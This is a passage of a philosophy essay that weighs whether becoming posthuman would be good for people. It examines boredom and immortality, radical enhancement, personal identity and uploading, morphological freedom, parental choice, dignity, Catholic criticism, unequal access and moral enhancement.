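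*Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2021) explains the reasoning behind the example. Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. Some are conditional on being alive. People want a good dinner tomorrow if they will be alive, but they don't stay alive for the sake of dinner. Others are categorical, such as the desire to finish a book or to fight for justice, and these give a person a reason to go on living. Williams sets two requirements for a future worth living for. The person living it must be the same person, which he seems to think means having some of the same categorical desires, and there must be some hope of satisfying those desires. He argues that, given enough time, one requirement will fail, because people will either exhaust their categorical desires or change them so much that they are no longer the same people.

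In 1994 John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures are repeatable. Against Professional Philosophy (2020), a philosophy blog, summarises him as saying that such pleasures need not wear out even in an endless life, as long as people space them out sensibly. One difficulty is that Williams's defenders would call good food and the like objects of conditional desire, which people want only if they are going to be alive anyway. But people can also want the same things as a reason to stay alive, and music seems to give plenty of people such a reason.

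The requirement that desires stay the same also looks too strict. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) points out that toddlers have good reason to grow up, even though as adults they will pursue things no toddler would consider. If a complete change of interests between the ages of two and forty is no objection to reaching forty, it is hard to see why a similar change after 200 should be an objection to reaching 240.

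Mitchell-Yellin finds a problem in the Makropulos example. If she has lost all her categorical desires, then by Williams's own standard she is no longer the same woman, so the original woman no longer exists to be bored. If she still has them but they no longer move her, then having a desire isn't enough to give someone a reason to live, and Williams needs something else that is. Mitchell-Yellin suggests values. Someone already wearing a watch has little reason to go on wanting it, but can still value it, take care of it and mind if somebody scratches it. The same is true of friends, careers and wild places. People who value something usually want to be around to look after it, and it may always need looking after. If this is right, the main danger in a very long life is that the things a person values will disappear as the world changes. Very old people usually complain that their friends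 have died, which seems to me to fit this account better than Williams's.

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Such a bet is less worrying if people can change their minds. Bostrom notes that a posthuman healthspan is only a capacity to stay healthy, and that people could stop using it whenever they liked. Someone who grew as bored as Makropulos after 300 years could choose to stop, as she did. That choice may be harder than it sounds, especially for anyone with a family, though letting ageing resume would be gentler than suicide. Boredom is therefore a serious objection to inescapable immortality, but a weak one to having the option of a few more centuries.

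It also answers Yudkowsky's challenge, though not with the number he asks for. Continued life stops being good for someone when they no longer value anything enough to keep living for it. Some people may reach that point at ninety, and others may never reach it.

### Whether more capacity is better

The case for greater intelligence or new emotions is weaker than the case for a longer healthy life, because people already know what healthy life is like. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises capacities to levels within or close to the present human range, but opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that a larger improvement can be worth less to a person than a smaller one. When people value a capacity for what it produces, more is usually better. But they also value capacities for the experience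 of using them and the achievements this makes possible, and Agar thinks these goods depend on the capacities staying on a human scale. Someone re-engineered to run a marathon in ten minutes would be very useful as a courier, but it is much less clear that they would still get what runners get out of marathons, or that anybody would want to watch.

Bostrom considers a related worry, that human art and challenges would become trivial to a posthuman. He replies that people who have learnt to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and that greater minds would find harder problems and create their own art. This is a good reason to think that posthumans would not be bored. Agar, however, asks whether human beings now have reason to want these replacements for what they might lose. He can accept that posthuman lives would be splendid for posthumans while disputing that people would benefit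 by becoming posthuman.

A more sweeping objection is that what is good for humans depends entirely on the human way of life, so becoming posthuman could no more benefit a human than becoming a rhododendron could benefit a clover. Bostrom answers that a clover has interests only in the sense that a clock "needs" winding. People literally have interests, and these depend partly on what they care about or would care about in other circumstances. He adds that a reason people have because they are human isn't necessarily a reason to stay human. For example, people who need sleep have a reason to sleep, but this doesn't give them a reason to remain creatures that need sleep. I think this answers the comparison with plants, but Agar can accept all of it because he appeals to what people actually care about, not to their nature as a species.

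In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Vaccari takes up the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's doubt that more memory must be better if memory is good in itself. Vaccari also stresses that a capacity is only as good as the use somebody makes of it. He borrows an example from the bioethicist Allen Buchanan and colleagues: Cynthia's unusual empathy would have suited her to social work, but she uses it to sell non-existent properties to pensioners. This is a weak counterexample to a claim about what is good for the person who has the capacity, since Cynthia may benefit greatly from the fraud. Vaccari's more relevant example is someone whose parents have made them a mathematical genius, but who would be happier drinking beer and watching soap operas.

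Bostrom can say that intelligence would normally be good for people, even if it does nothing for this particular person. But nobody knows what normally happens to people with superhuman minds, because no such people exist. He therefore assumes a society of posthumans that suits its members about as well as present societies suit humans, and he makes clear that he is not predicting one. That is a fair assumption in an argument about what would be good, but it means his conclusion would not cover a lone superhuman living among people who feared them.

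In *Posthuman Bliss?* (2021), Susan Levin argues that transhumanists treat mental faculties as separate components, as if technicians could turn up reasoning and turn down anger without affecting anything else, while brain research suggests that thought and emotion are closely entangled. The mice that remembered better and also felt more pain are a small example. This entanglement makes it risky to judge an enhancement only by the capacity it is meant to improve, and the risk presumably grows with the size of the change. Large improvements may still be possible, since education and psychotherapy also work on entangled brains.

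### Choosing what nobody can imagine

Bostrom describes how a person might become posthuman. At first a bad knee heals, difficult books begin to make sense, and the person gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band. By their 170th birthday they are listening to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". It is easy to want to play in the jazz band, but the later music is harder to assess because Bostrom says only that it is much better.

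Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value to explain how people could already value something like this. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) defines a value, roughly, as anything people would be inclined to value under ideal conditions for judging it. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom says more concretely that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. Someone who has never heard Bach's Mass in B minor may already value it in this sense, if they would love it on hearing it properly. Likewise, some posthuman experiences may be values for people today who cannot yet appreciate them. If so, people could pursue those experiences without giving up their present values.

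The theory shows that this is possible but provides no way of finding out which posthuman experiences qualify. Agar, whom Vaccari cites, gives the example of posthumans with a much keener sense of smell, who might regard the scent of dog excrement as a refined pleasure. Nobody would conclude that people value that scent now. One could reply that giving someone a dog's nose changes what they are disposed to like, while Lewis's test concerns what people with their present dispositions would want if they knew more. But Bostrom's most exotic examples are emotions that human brains have no machinery to feel, and adding that machinery would also change people's dispositions. He needs to distinguish getting to know a thing from being altered so as to like it, and for radical enhancement that may be impossible. On a related point, Lewis wrote that his theory does not quite imply that different things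 would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but "it comes too close for comfort".

Bostrom also argues that far more lives are open to someone with posthuman capacities than to a human, so it would be surprising if the human ones included all the best. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and suggests that there are probably riches out there. He is probably right. But a larger territory is also likely to contain worse places than any in the valley, and a traveller can't tell from its size alone whether he will reach a better place or a worse one. Unlike anyone considering a radical enhancement, the tribe has a report from someone who has seen the territory, and its members can walk home.

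The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why nobody can settle such a choice by imagining the result. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learnt in any other way, and some also change what they care about. Her example is the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they tell you that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. You cannot work out what it would be like for you, and you cannot rely on your present preferences, because becoming a vampire would change them. Your friends' testimony does not help much, since they may be glad because being a vampire is good or because becoming one makes people glad to be one. Paul thinks a person can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what such a life is like, whatever it turns out to be.

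This affects the claim that people who have a capacity are the best judges of its value. Bostrom supports that claim by pointing out that many people think life with paraplegia would not be worth living, while most people who have become paraplegic disagree. People with paraplegia surely know more about it, but they generally do not say that losing the use of their legs was an improvement. Their contentment shows how well people adapt, and enhanced people would presumably adapt too. If most enhanced people were glad of the change, this would be good evidence that their lives were worth living, but weaker evidence that their lives were better than before. An extra decade of health raises the problem much less, because a person of eighty still has roughly the values they had at seventy.

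Vaccari goes further, arguing that posthumanity is too unknown to be a reason for doing anything. He says people can want to become posthuman because it would be better only if they can see posthumans as beings like themselves and make sense of their values. In his example, someone who has never kite-surfed can decide to try it for reasons they understand: it is safe, it looks fun, and they like taking risks. Posthumanity, he thinks, would result from countless choices by people with different aims, with each change altering the circumstances and values behind the next, so nobody can predict what it would be like.

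He then examines four ways in which Bostrom, as Vaccari reads him, tries to show that posthuman life would be better.

| Basis for the claim | Example or reasoning | Vaccari's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing possible lives | A long life full of love and achievement is better than a short one in poverty and isolation | The comparison works in particular cases, but nobody can extend it through generations of enhanced people |
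| Intrinsic value | Most people would like to be a bit cleverer even if it gave them no advantage over others | Whether a capacity makes life better depends on circumstances and on how its owner uses it |
| Shared value | Great numbers of people seek health, intelligence and happiness | Popularity does not make something good, and transhumanist values are less universal than they seem |
| Absolute value | Posthumans could enter a larger realm of possible experience | Nothing shows that a larger realm is better, or which part of it to aim for |

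The objections to absolute value seem correct to me. If access to more kinds of experience were good regardless of what they were, gills would be as worthwhile an enhancement as wisdom. The other objections are less damaging, because Vaccari wants a foundation firm enough to guarantee that a distant posthuman civilisation would be better for humanity as a whole, while the 2008 essay claims only that, for most individuals, some posthuman life could be good for them. Five hundred years of vigour with an ordinary mind is one such life, and it is easy to understand.

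Vaccari is also too quick to conclude that something unknown can never be a reason to act. People fund basic research and emigrate to countries they have never seen. They need some reason to think the odds are favourable and some protection if they are wrong. Bostrom partly concedes this when he recommends exploring the posthuman realm carefully, in small steps, and learning from other people's experience. Vaccari does show that "posthumanity" is useless as a goal for guiding our choices. He concludes that individual enhancements should be judged case by case, a position Bostrom has also defended. Vaccari also objects that people have more urgent needs than enhancement, but this objection is about priorities and leaves open whether posthuman lives would be good.

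### Whether the posthuman would still be you

Suppose that Joseph Haydn had a much better life than one Joe Bloggs. It doesn't follow that it would be good for Bloggs to turn into Haydn. He would lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality, and at the end there might be no Bloggs left to enjoy the symphonies. Bostrom uses this example to introduce the problem of personal identity, and argues that becoming posthuman need not be like that. A person is most likely to survive, he suggests, if:

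- the change adds capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- it happens gradually;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- they can still exercise their old capacities from time to time;
- they keep their memories and many of their basic desires;
- they keep many of their relationships;
- the change makes sense as part of their life story.

Bostrom does not think all seven conditions are necessary, since people survive emigration and religious conversion without meeting every one. In *Transhumanist Values*, he adds that people can survive larger gains in their capacities than losses. Brain damage can destroy someone's memories and character, but learning a great deal usually does not.

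Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, from continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of such links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being twenty, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being twenty. Parfit thought that when people think about their survival, they have reason to care about these relations and not about identity itself. Connectedness comes in degrees, so on his view survival can matter more or less.

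A slow enhancement over three hundred years would preserve continuity, but connectedness might almost vanish. Suppose someone keeps 90 per cent of their direct links in each decade. After thirty decades they would have 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, of the original links. The person at the end would have little connection to the one at the beginning, even though no single decade would feel like dying. The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued on similar grounds that a lifespan of two hundred years or more would be undesirable. Bostrom replies that people can have projects lasting centuries, that better memory would preserve the links, and that by Glannon's reasoning a small child should not want to grow up. The point about memory is the most useful, because it suggests that technology could change the rate of loss. If the rate fell to 1 per cent a decade, about 74 per cent of the links would remain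 after three hundred years.

How disruptive a sudden enhancement would be depends on what it changes. If doctors stopped a person's ageing overnight, the person would have the same mind and a longer life expectancy. Bostrom compares this to pardoning a prisoner who was due to die the next day and can now expect forty more years. The prisoner's life expectancy grows more than 14,000-fold, but he is still the same man. A tenfold increase in intelligence overnight would be much more disruptive. The person might stop believing in their religion, their politics and their marriage, even though nothing had been removed from their brain. Since a new capacity can cause someone to lose convictions, the contrast between adding and removing is less reassuring than it first looks.

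Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, whose studies Mitchell-Yellin describes, asked people to imagine meeting an acquaintance again after forty years. People were most likely to judge that the acquaintance was no longer the same person if he or she had lost moral traits, such as sensitivity to suffering, and less likely if memory, intellect or perception had changed. They also judged that frontotemporal dementia, which mainly affects moral traits, alters who someone is more than Alzheimer's disease, which mainly affects memory. These studies record people's beliefs about identity, which may be wrong, and Nichols himself has interpreted them as being about how similar someone remains. But anyone deciding whether to accept an enhancement will have such beliefs, which give people more reason to be wary of treatments that alter their emotions and values than of treatments that improve memory.

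Uploading raises the problem most sharply. It would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its computations on a computer. A person could then keep back-up copies and travel as information at the speed of light. If a person is a pattern of information, the upload might be that person. But suppose the scan leaves the original brain unharmed, and someone gets up from the table with the same memories as the upload. They cannot both be identical to the person who lay down, because they are not identical to each other. The one with the original brain seems to have the better claim, and it would be odd if the upload could become that person just because somebody destroyed the brain.

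Parfit and the philosopher Susan Schneider draw nearly opposite lessons from duplication. Parfit concluded that a future with the right psychological relations is about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not it contains the same person. In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider argues that an upload would at best be a copy, so someone who uploaded in the hope of living longer might instead cause their own death. She also asks those who think that people are patterns how much a pattern can change before it becomes a different one, a question that also applies to radical enhancement without computers. Since neither philosopher has persuaded everyone, uploading is a poor bet for a healthy person, who has a great deal to lose if Schneider is right and usually loses little by waiting, but it might be a reasonable one for someone with a week to live.

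Bostrom's main reply to worries about identity is the example of growing up. Adults have far greater capacities than they had as infants and remember almost nothing of infancy. If growing up preserves identity, so would an equally deep transformation into a posthuman. If it does not, losing one's identity need not be a misfortune. This is a very good reply to anyone who thinks large changes are always bad, but it is weaker for adults with settled values, because toddlers have few convictions, friendships or promises to lose. Bostrom does consider a Mr Bloggs who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might be bad overall for such a man. Bostrom calls this a special case, and points out that most people could keep their commitments, and perhaps fulfil them better, with greater capacities.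 It is less certain that they would still want to, since a spouse with a vastly greater mind might find the marriage difficult.

### How much of the thesis survives

Taken literally, the claim that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people survives nearly all of these objections, because it only requires that such a benefit be possible. A person deciding what to do needs to know what is likely, and the case for that is stronger for some changes than for others. More years of good health would probably be good for most people, provided they could stop when they had had enough. Gradual improvements in understanding and emotional balance would probably be good too, as long as people kept most of what they care about and could reverse changes they regretted. The evidence of benefit gets weaker as the changes get larger, and for minds with unheard-of emotions there is little more than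 a respectable argument for exploring carefully.

This is more modest than the vision of new art forms and superhuman music, but it is still transhumanist, since a long enough healthspan makes a person posthuman in Bostrom's sense. The posthuman life most likely to be good for people now alive is therefore one that most of them would recognise. They would have the same sort of mind, the same friends if those friends also took the treatment, and several hundred more years to see them.

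## From a better life to a right, a duty or a public programme

If a treatment gave people a few hundred more healthy years, and nearly everyone who took it was glad they did, people would have a reason to want it. It doesn't follow that the law should permit it, that parents ought to give it to their children, or that taxpayers should pay for it. Each of those conclusions also needs a premise about something other than the recipient's well-being.

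| Conclusion | Further premise |
|---|---|
| Adults may alter themselves | Adults have authority over their own bodies, and the change does not seriously harm others |
| Parents may enhance their children | Parents may make this choice for someone who cannot consent, within limits set by the child's interests |
| Parents ought to enhance their children | The child's expected well-being outweighs the parents' reasons for doing something else |
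| The state should pay | The money would do more good, or do it more fairly, than it would elsewhere |
| Somebody may expose people who did not choose the change | Those people would accept the risk, or a legitimate public decision can accept it for them |

### The right to alter oneself

Transhumanists call the right to change one's own body "morphological freedom". Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives it from rights that most liberals already accept. He argues that people have a right to live and to seek happiness. To do either, they must be free to act, and they are not free if somebody else controls their bodies. So if a person's happiness requires dyed hair or a change of sex, they must be free to make that change. Sandberg sees no dividing line between body and mind, so he extends the right to changes in the brain.

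This is a negative right. Nobody may stop people from changing themselves or force them to change, but nobody has to help. Someone who wants green skin may have it, but cannot demand that others pay for it or approve. The right does not depend on the change being good for the person, just as freedom of speech does not depend on people talking sense. Arguments that posthuman lives would be better are therefore almost irrelevant to it.

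Sandberg's most persuasive argument is about people who don't want to change. He imagines a health official who could save money by curing disabled people. Many would be delighted, but others have built their self-image around their condition and would see a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. Sandberg thinks a ban on forced treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce those who refused as a waste of public resources. He may be right, but protecting them from such pressure requires other people to treat them decently, which is more than a negative right demands. A right to refuse also offers little protection to an employee whose rivals all take a drug that lets them work longer hours.

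Sandberg also claims that no social circumstances can justify overruling the right. A critic in The New Atlantis, an American journal, describes morphological freedom as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its logical extreme. Sandberg's claim is too strong. If someone altered their immune system so that they could carry a deadly infection without falling ill, their neighbours would have good reason to intervene. Bostrom is more moderate. He allows restrictions on choices that substantially affect other people, but does not count their disgust as such an effect.

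Sandberg limits his own case to informed, consenting adults, and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a troublesome exception. This exception is large, because transhumanists hope to give people control over their moods and desires. Unlike a new pair of legs, a change to a person's desires may also remove their wish to complain about it.

### Choosing for children

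Children can't consent to what their parents do before they are born. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that parents should normally decide which reproductive technologies to use, and that society may step in to prevent harmful genetic changes, as it does in cases of neglect. On this view, parents may enhance their children. The philosopher Julian Savulescu had gone further in 2001, proposing a principle of procreative beneficence. *The moral obligation to create children* (Savulescu and Kahane, 2009) defends a version in which prospective parents have a "significant moral reason" to choose, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the highest well-being based on its genes.

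Savulescu's principle is about selecting a child, which differs from improving one. Suppose a couple have two embryos, and a child from the first would probably be healthier. Choosing the first doesn't make any child healthier, because the second would have become somebody else. On a person-affecting view, then, the choice benefits no child. The principle seems to need an impersonal view, on which all possible future lives count in judging an outcome. Editing an embryo doesn't raise this difficulty, at least for modest edits, because it would make one particular child better off. So the premise that enhancement is good for those who get it gives some support to a duty to edit, but it supports a duty to select only when combined with a claim from population ethics.

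The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that Savulescu wrongly treats a reason to do something as an obligation to do it. Even excellent parents don't do many of the things that would be good for their children. Sparrow also argues that Savulescu's principle would make parents complicit in oppression. In a racist or homophobic society, a child whom bigots would leave alone can expect an easier life, so parents would have a reason to select that child. He concludes that the principle has more in common with the old eugenics than Savulescu acknowledges.

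The wording "significant moral reason" deals with some of this, since other reasons can outweigh it, including the reason not to cooperate with bigots. But a principle that is so easily outweighed is much weaker than a duty. It also matters who applies the principle, because parents who consider expected well-being are doing something quite ordinary, while a government that ranked possible children by it would be repeating much of what people feared from eugenics.

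Other philosophers worry about what designed children would think of themselves. Hans Jonas described the power of the living over their descendants as a future "bondage of the living to the dead". Bostrom replies that technologically advanced descendants could undo whatever they disliked. This may be true of the species, but a designed person still could not change the childhood she had already had.

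Jürgen Habermas argues, more carefully, that people who know that somebody programmed their hereditary features may feel less free to choose their own lives, and may no longer stand as equals to the people who programmed them. Bostrom answers that a person whose parents chose her genes has as much choice as one whose genes came by chance, and more if the changes made her healthier or more capable. He adds that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. If playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, he doubts that anyone would ban it on the grounds that a child might one day feel programmed to play the violin.

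These are good replies to the worry about freedom, but they don't fully answer the one about equality. A teenager can argue with a father who insists on piano practice, and can eventually quit, but she can't do either with a trait he chose for her before birth. How much this matters depends on the trait. Hardly anyone would resent resistance to malaria, because it helps with almost any plan of life, but a child designed to be a concert pianist might well resent her long fingers if she wanted to be a jockey. Habermas therefore gives parents a reason to avoid choices that serve their own ambitions, but not much reason to refuse changes that would improve a child's general health.

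### From glasses and vaccines to radical change

Transhumanists often defend radical change by pointing to what people already do. Sandberg (2019), in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, starts from plastic surgery, sports medicine, glasses and vaccines. Bostrom compares modern people with hunter-gatherers. We read, telephone each other, buy food in supermarkets and live about three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene. A hunter-gatherer might already think us posthuman, but nobody thinks these changes have taken away our moral status.

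As an argument for accepting radical enhancement, this would run:

1. Glasses, vaccines and literacy are acceptable ways of extending human capacities.
2. Radical enhancements differ from them only in degree.
3. A difference in degree cannot make an acceptable thing unacceptable.
4. So radical enhancements are acceptable.

The third premise is false. Two aspirins and two hundred differ only in degree, but the larger dose can kill. A long series of harmless steps can also lead to an outcome nobody would have agreed to at the start, particularly if each step changes the tastes of the people judging the next one.

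The second premise is doubtful too. People can take glasses off. Researchers have tested vaccines on very large numbers of people, and a vaccine mostly trains the immune system to make a response it could have learnt from the infection. By contrast, a treatment that rebuilt the brain might be irreversible, and its first users would have no earlier users to consult. These differences concern safety, knowledge and control, and a critic can point to them without claiming that nature is sacred.

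The same argument can also support the opposite conclusion. In his essay *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004), Michael Sandel agrees that designing children resembles the way ambitious parents already drill them for sport and university entrance, but he concludes that there is something wrong with the drilling. Showing that two practices are alike gives people a reason to judge them alike, but not a reason to approve of both rather than neither.

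Consistency still requires someone who accepts vaccines but rejects an enhancement to name a difference that matters. It is not enough that the enhancement is artificial or takes the body beyond its normal powers. Bostrom's comparison with hunter-gatherers is also good evidence for the point he uses it to make, that great changes in human capacities need not destroy human dignity.

Vaccines are a difficult example for anyone who wants to leave everything to individual choice, because they often protect people other than the patient. That protection is a large part of the case for funding them publicly and sometimes for making them compulsory. The same case could not be made for an enhancement that only helped its user outscore other people in examinations.

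### Dignity

Leon Kass believes that people should respect their own given nature as a special gift. He argues that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might too. He predicts that complete technical mastery of human nature would leave people feeble and mediocre, and that man at his moment of triumph would become "a contented cow". Bostrom replies that nature is a poor guide to what is worth keeping, because its gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and our own nature disposes us to murder and rape. He accepts that some changes could degrade people, but sees no support for Kass's claim that degradation is inevitable.

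Critics and defenders of enhancement may partly mean different things by "dignity". Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, an inalienable right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence or nobility of character. A contented cow lacks the second kind, as do many unenhanced people, but posthumans could have both.

Francis Fukuyama is more concerned with moral status. He thinks that human equality rests on an essential quality that all humans share, which he calls "Factor X", and that giving up the idea of a special human dignity is dangerous because infants, disabled people or the unenhanced might lose the protection they now have. Bostrom answers that societies can extend respect to new groups without taking it from others. Western societies did this when they gave full moral status to women, to men without property and to people who are not white, and they could do it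 again for posthumans.

This shows that equal status for humans and posthumans is possible, and it is hard to see what principle would rule it out. Unenhanced humans, however, might not be able to argue, as excluded groups of the past could, that they are just as capable as those who exclude them. Fukuyama can say that this is why he wants equality to rest on being human. But most people already believe that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities have full moral status, so status evidently need not depend on ability. The remaining danger is political, because posthumans might not respect equal status.

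The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi want to treat all inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. They expect posthumans to see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and think humans might strike first. Bostrom thinks a continuum of differently enhanced people is more likely than two hostile species. He notes that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already enslave the shortest 10 per cent, and that laws and institutions help to prevent such things. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because tall people have no monopoly on weapons or money. If a few people became vastly more intelligent, they might be able to evade the institutions that restrain everyone else. Bostrom accepts this in the extreme case, and says that anyone who wanted to create or become a being that could take over the planet would first have to ensure that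 it had humane inclinations.

### Giftedness and Catholic teaching

Sandel would object to enhancement even if it were safe, fair and freely available. He says the problem is "not the drift to mechanism but the drive to mastery", as quoted in Books & Culture's *Content & Context* (2004). He fears that parents who choose their children's talents will lose what the theologian William May called "openness to the unbidden", the readiness to love a child whose traits they did not choose. He is not asking people to refuse medicine.

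Sandel has surely described a real virtue, and a parent who treated a daughter as a disappointing purchase would lack it. But parents can choose one trait and still welcome the rest, as parents who vaccinate their children do. A reviewer of his later book, also called *The Case Against Perfection*, thought it "more a lyrical plea for reverence and humility" than a watertight case. That seems about right, because the book gives parents good advice about their attitude but doesn't establish that the law should forbid the treatment.

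Catholic authorities have written about transhumanism several times since the start of 2025. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence from the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education, argues that transhumanism treats the body more as an obstacle than as an integral part of the person. It holds that a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul, so the body shares in human dignity. This objection is strong against people who want to leave their bodies behind and live on a computer, but much weaker against those who want to keep a healthy body for another century, because they seem to value the body.

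The International Theological Commission, which advises the Church, develops the criticism in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). It asks whether "resentment" towards real life is a good starting point for progress, and fears that an immortal elite might come to regard everyone else as primitive. It also insists that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life, and that disability can be an opportunity for wisdom and beauty. Sandberg gives a fair answer to the charge of resentment. He says people often change themselves because they want to become better, not because they are unhappy with who they are. Someone can learn a language, for example, without hating their earlier ignorance of it.

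In his May encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) says that the key issue is the vision behind technology rather than technology itself. He warns that if people regard the human being as something to be perfected or surpassed, they will more easily accept that some lives are less worthy than others. He also believes that people flourish "not despite limitations, but often through them". In his view, illness and failure can teach compassion, and removing all suffering would eventually extinguish love and desire.

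The warning about unworthy lives doesn't depend on theology, and the history of eugenics gives it some support. It applies most clearly to a programme for improving the species, and much less to an adult who takes a pill. The argument from limitations has a gap. Grief can make people kinder, but nobody concludes that doctors should let more patients die. Leo XIV agrees that relieving suffering is right, and he accepts technology that "unlocks new possibilities" as long as people keep the capacity for relationship and love. People who lived for three hundred years would still lose friends, make mistakes and die, so to rule out such a life he would need to show that love requires people to be frail by the age of eighty.

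His deeper disagreement with transhumanists is about where fulfilment comes from. He thinks there is an authentic way to become "more than human", through God's grace, which no technology can provide. A transhumanist who does not believe in God will reject this, but a believer could accept it and still want treatment for ageing.

### Unequal access and cancelled advantages

If enhancements are expensive, the rich will probably get them first. Sandberg expects this to be temporary, because the cost of technology generally falls quickly relative to wages, and new technologies now spread in much less than a human generation. Phones fit this pattern better than medicine does. A treatment that needs a skilled surgeon, or a separate design for each patient, may stay expensive. Even a short delay matters when the treatment prevents death, since someone who dies before the price falls gains nothing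 from it. Early users of a cognitive enhancement might also use their advantage to earn more and buy the next one.

Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, society should develop the technologies he hopes for as fast as possible, because about 150,000 people die every day without access to them. Some writers have since used daily deaths to argue for building superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't think his condition of wide access is a reason to hold back until everyone can benefit, but speed and wide access can conflict. A company might develop a treatment faster if it could charge whatever it liked than if it had to supply everyone.

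Forbidding a treatment until everyone can have it would deprive some people without helping anyone, unless early use makes others worse off. Whether it does depends largely on the kind of benefit. Health is good for a person however healthy the neighbours are. Other advantages are positional, meaning that they consist in being ahead of other people. Suppose a hundred students compete for ten university places, and each can buy a £1,000 pill that improves examination results equally. A student who buys it alone gains an advantage, but if all of them buy it, they have spent £100,000 and there are still ten places. Each student has a reason to buy the pill, but as a group they would be better off if nobody could.

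Most real enhancements would have both competitive and wider benefits. A better memory might help a student beat her classmates, and later help her notice that two drugs are dangerous together. Vaccari reports that Bostrom favours promoting enhancements with "positive externalities", meaning benefits to people other than the user, along with policies to reduce inequality and careful regulation of what parents may choose. These are sensible conditions for public spending, because a benefit to the user is not enough to justify it. Even the pill benefits a student if no one else takes it.

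### What existing remedies could do first

Vaccari objects to a public programme mainly because he thinks other needs should take priority. He argues that people sincerely committed to human benefit should help those in most need with the means already available. Children die from hunger and from diseases that cheap medicine could prevent. He quotes Langdon Winner: "Better genes and electronic implants? Hell, what about potable water?" Vaccari's figure of 40,000 such deaths a day is out of date. United Nations estimates for recent years put all deaths of children under five at about a third of that, which is still enough to support his argument.

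He thinks transhumanists could answer the objection, but only by showing that new technologies would help people faster, more cheaply or more widely than the old methods, or would succeed where those methods fail. He also argues that the world's failure to distribute food and medicine is evidence about how well it would distribute enhancements. Bostrom's promise of wide access looks rather optimistic in that light. The International Theological Commission similarly worries that transhumanist dreams divert attention and resources from urgent problems.

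One reply is that almost any spending on opera, telescopes or advanced cancer care is open to the same complaint. Another is that governments can do more than one thing, and money taken from ageing research would not necessarily go to wells. Both replies are reasonable, but neither gives a positive reason to spend public money on the research. That requires comparing the likely results. Suppose £10 million spent on clean water would reliably provide 10,000 years of healthy life, while the same sum spent on research would have a 1 per cent chance of providing 100,000. The research would then provide an expected 1,000 years, a tenth as much as the water. With a 20 per cent chance, it would provide an expected 20,000 years, twice as much as the water, though the benefits might go to people who were already much better off.

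Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they will differ between projects. Research on ageing might do well in such a comparison, because ageing contributes to so many diseases and affects rich and poor alike. A project to let people see infrared would almost certainly do badly. Vaccari's objection therefore rules out public funding justified only by the general idea that posthuman lives would be good, but not all public funding. The objection has little force against a private citizen's right to alter herself, unless she has a duty to give her money to the poor.

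### Greater powers and moral improvement

Some of the danger from enhancement comes from what enhanced people might do to others. In a 2008 article and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that doing great harm is generally easier than doing comparable good. One person can kill many people in minutes, but can rarely save as many as quickly. As scientific knowledge and cognitive ability grow, more people will be able to cause a catastrophe, and it may take only one of them to do it.

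The risk that someone will release a pandemic virus rises with the number of people able to make one, even if no individual becomes more likely to release it. Suppose each person with the ability has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a virus in a given year, independently of the others. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance of at least one release that year is about 0.1 per cent. If a million people have it, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

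Persson and Savulescu concluded that people urgently need to become morally better, and that drugs or genetic changes might help by strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They also suggested that safe moral enhancement, if developed, should be compulsory, because those who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. This conflicts with morphological freedom, so two people who both favour enhancement can disagree about the right to refuse it.

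The philosopher John Harris, who has argued that humans should take control of their own evolution, rejected the proposal. He objected that good actions are worth something only if people are free to do wrong, and that a treatment which made wrongdoing impossible would take that freedom away. He also thought that morality depends heavily on reasoning, so education and cognitive enhancement are among the best means of moral improvement, and that cleverer people would be better at finding cures and defences.

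Persson and Savulescu replied that kind people are not less free than cruel ones. Someone who would never torture a child hasn't lost any freedom worth having, and a drug that made more people like that need not control them. This answers Harris's point about freedom well, provided the drug works by making people care about the right things. His point about defence is harder to dismiss, because knowledge makes the world more dangerous only if attackers gain more from it than defenders do. His confidence in reasoning is less convincing, because intelligent people have planned terrible crimes.

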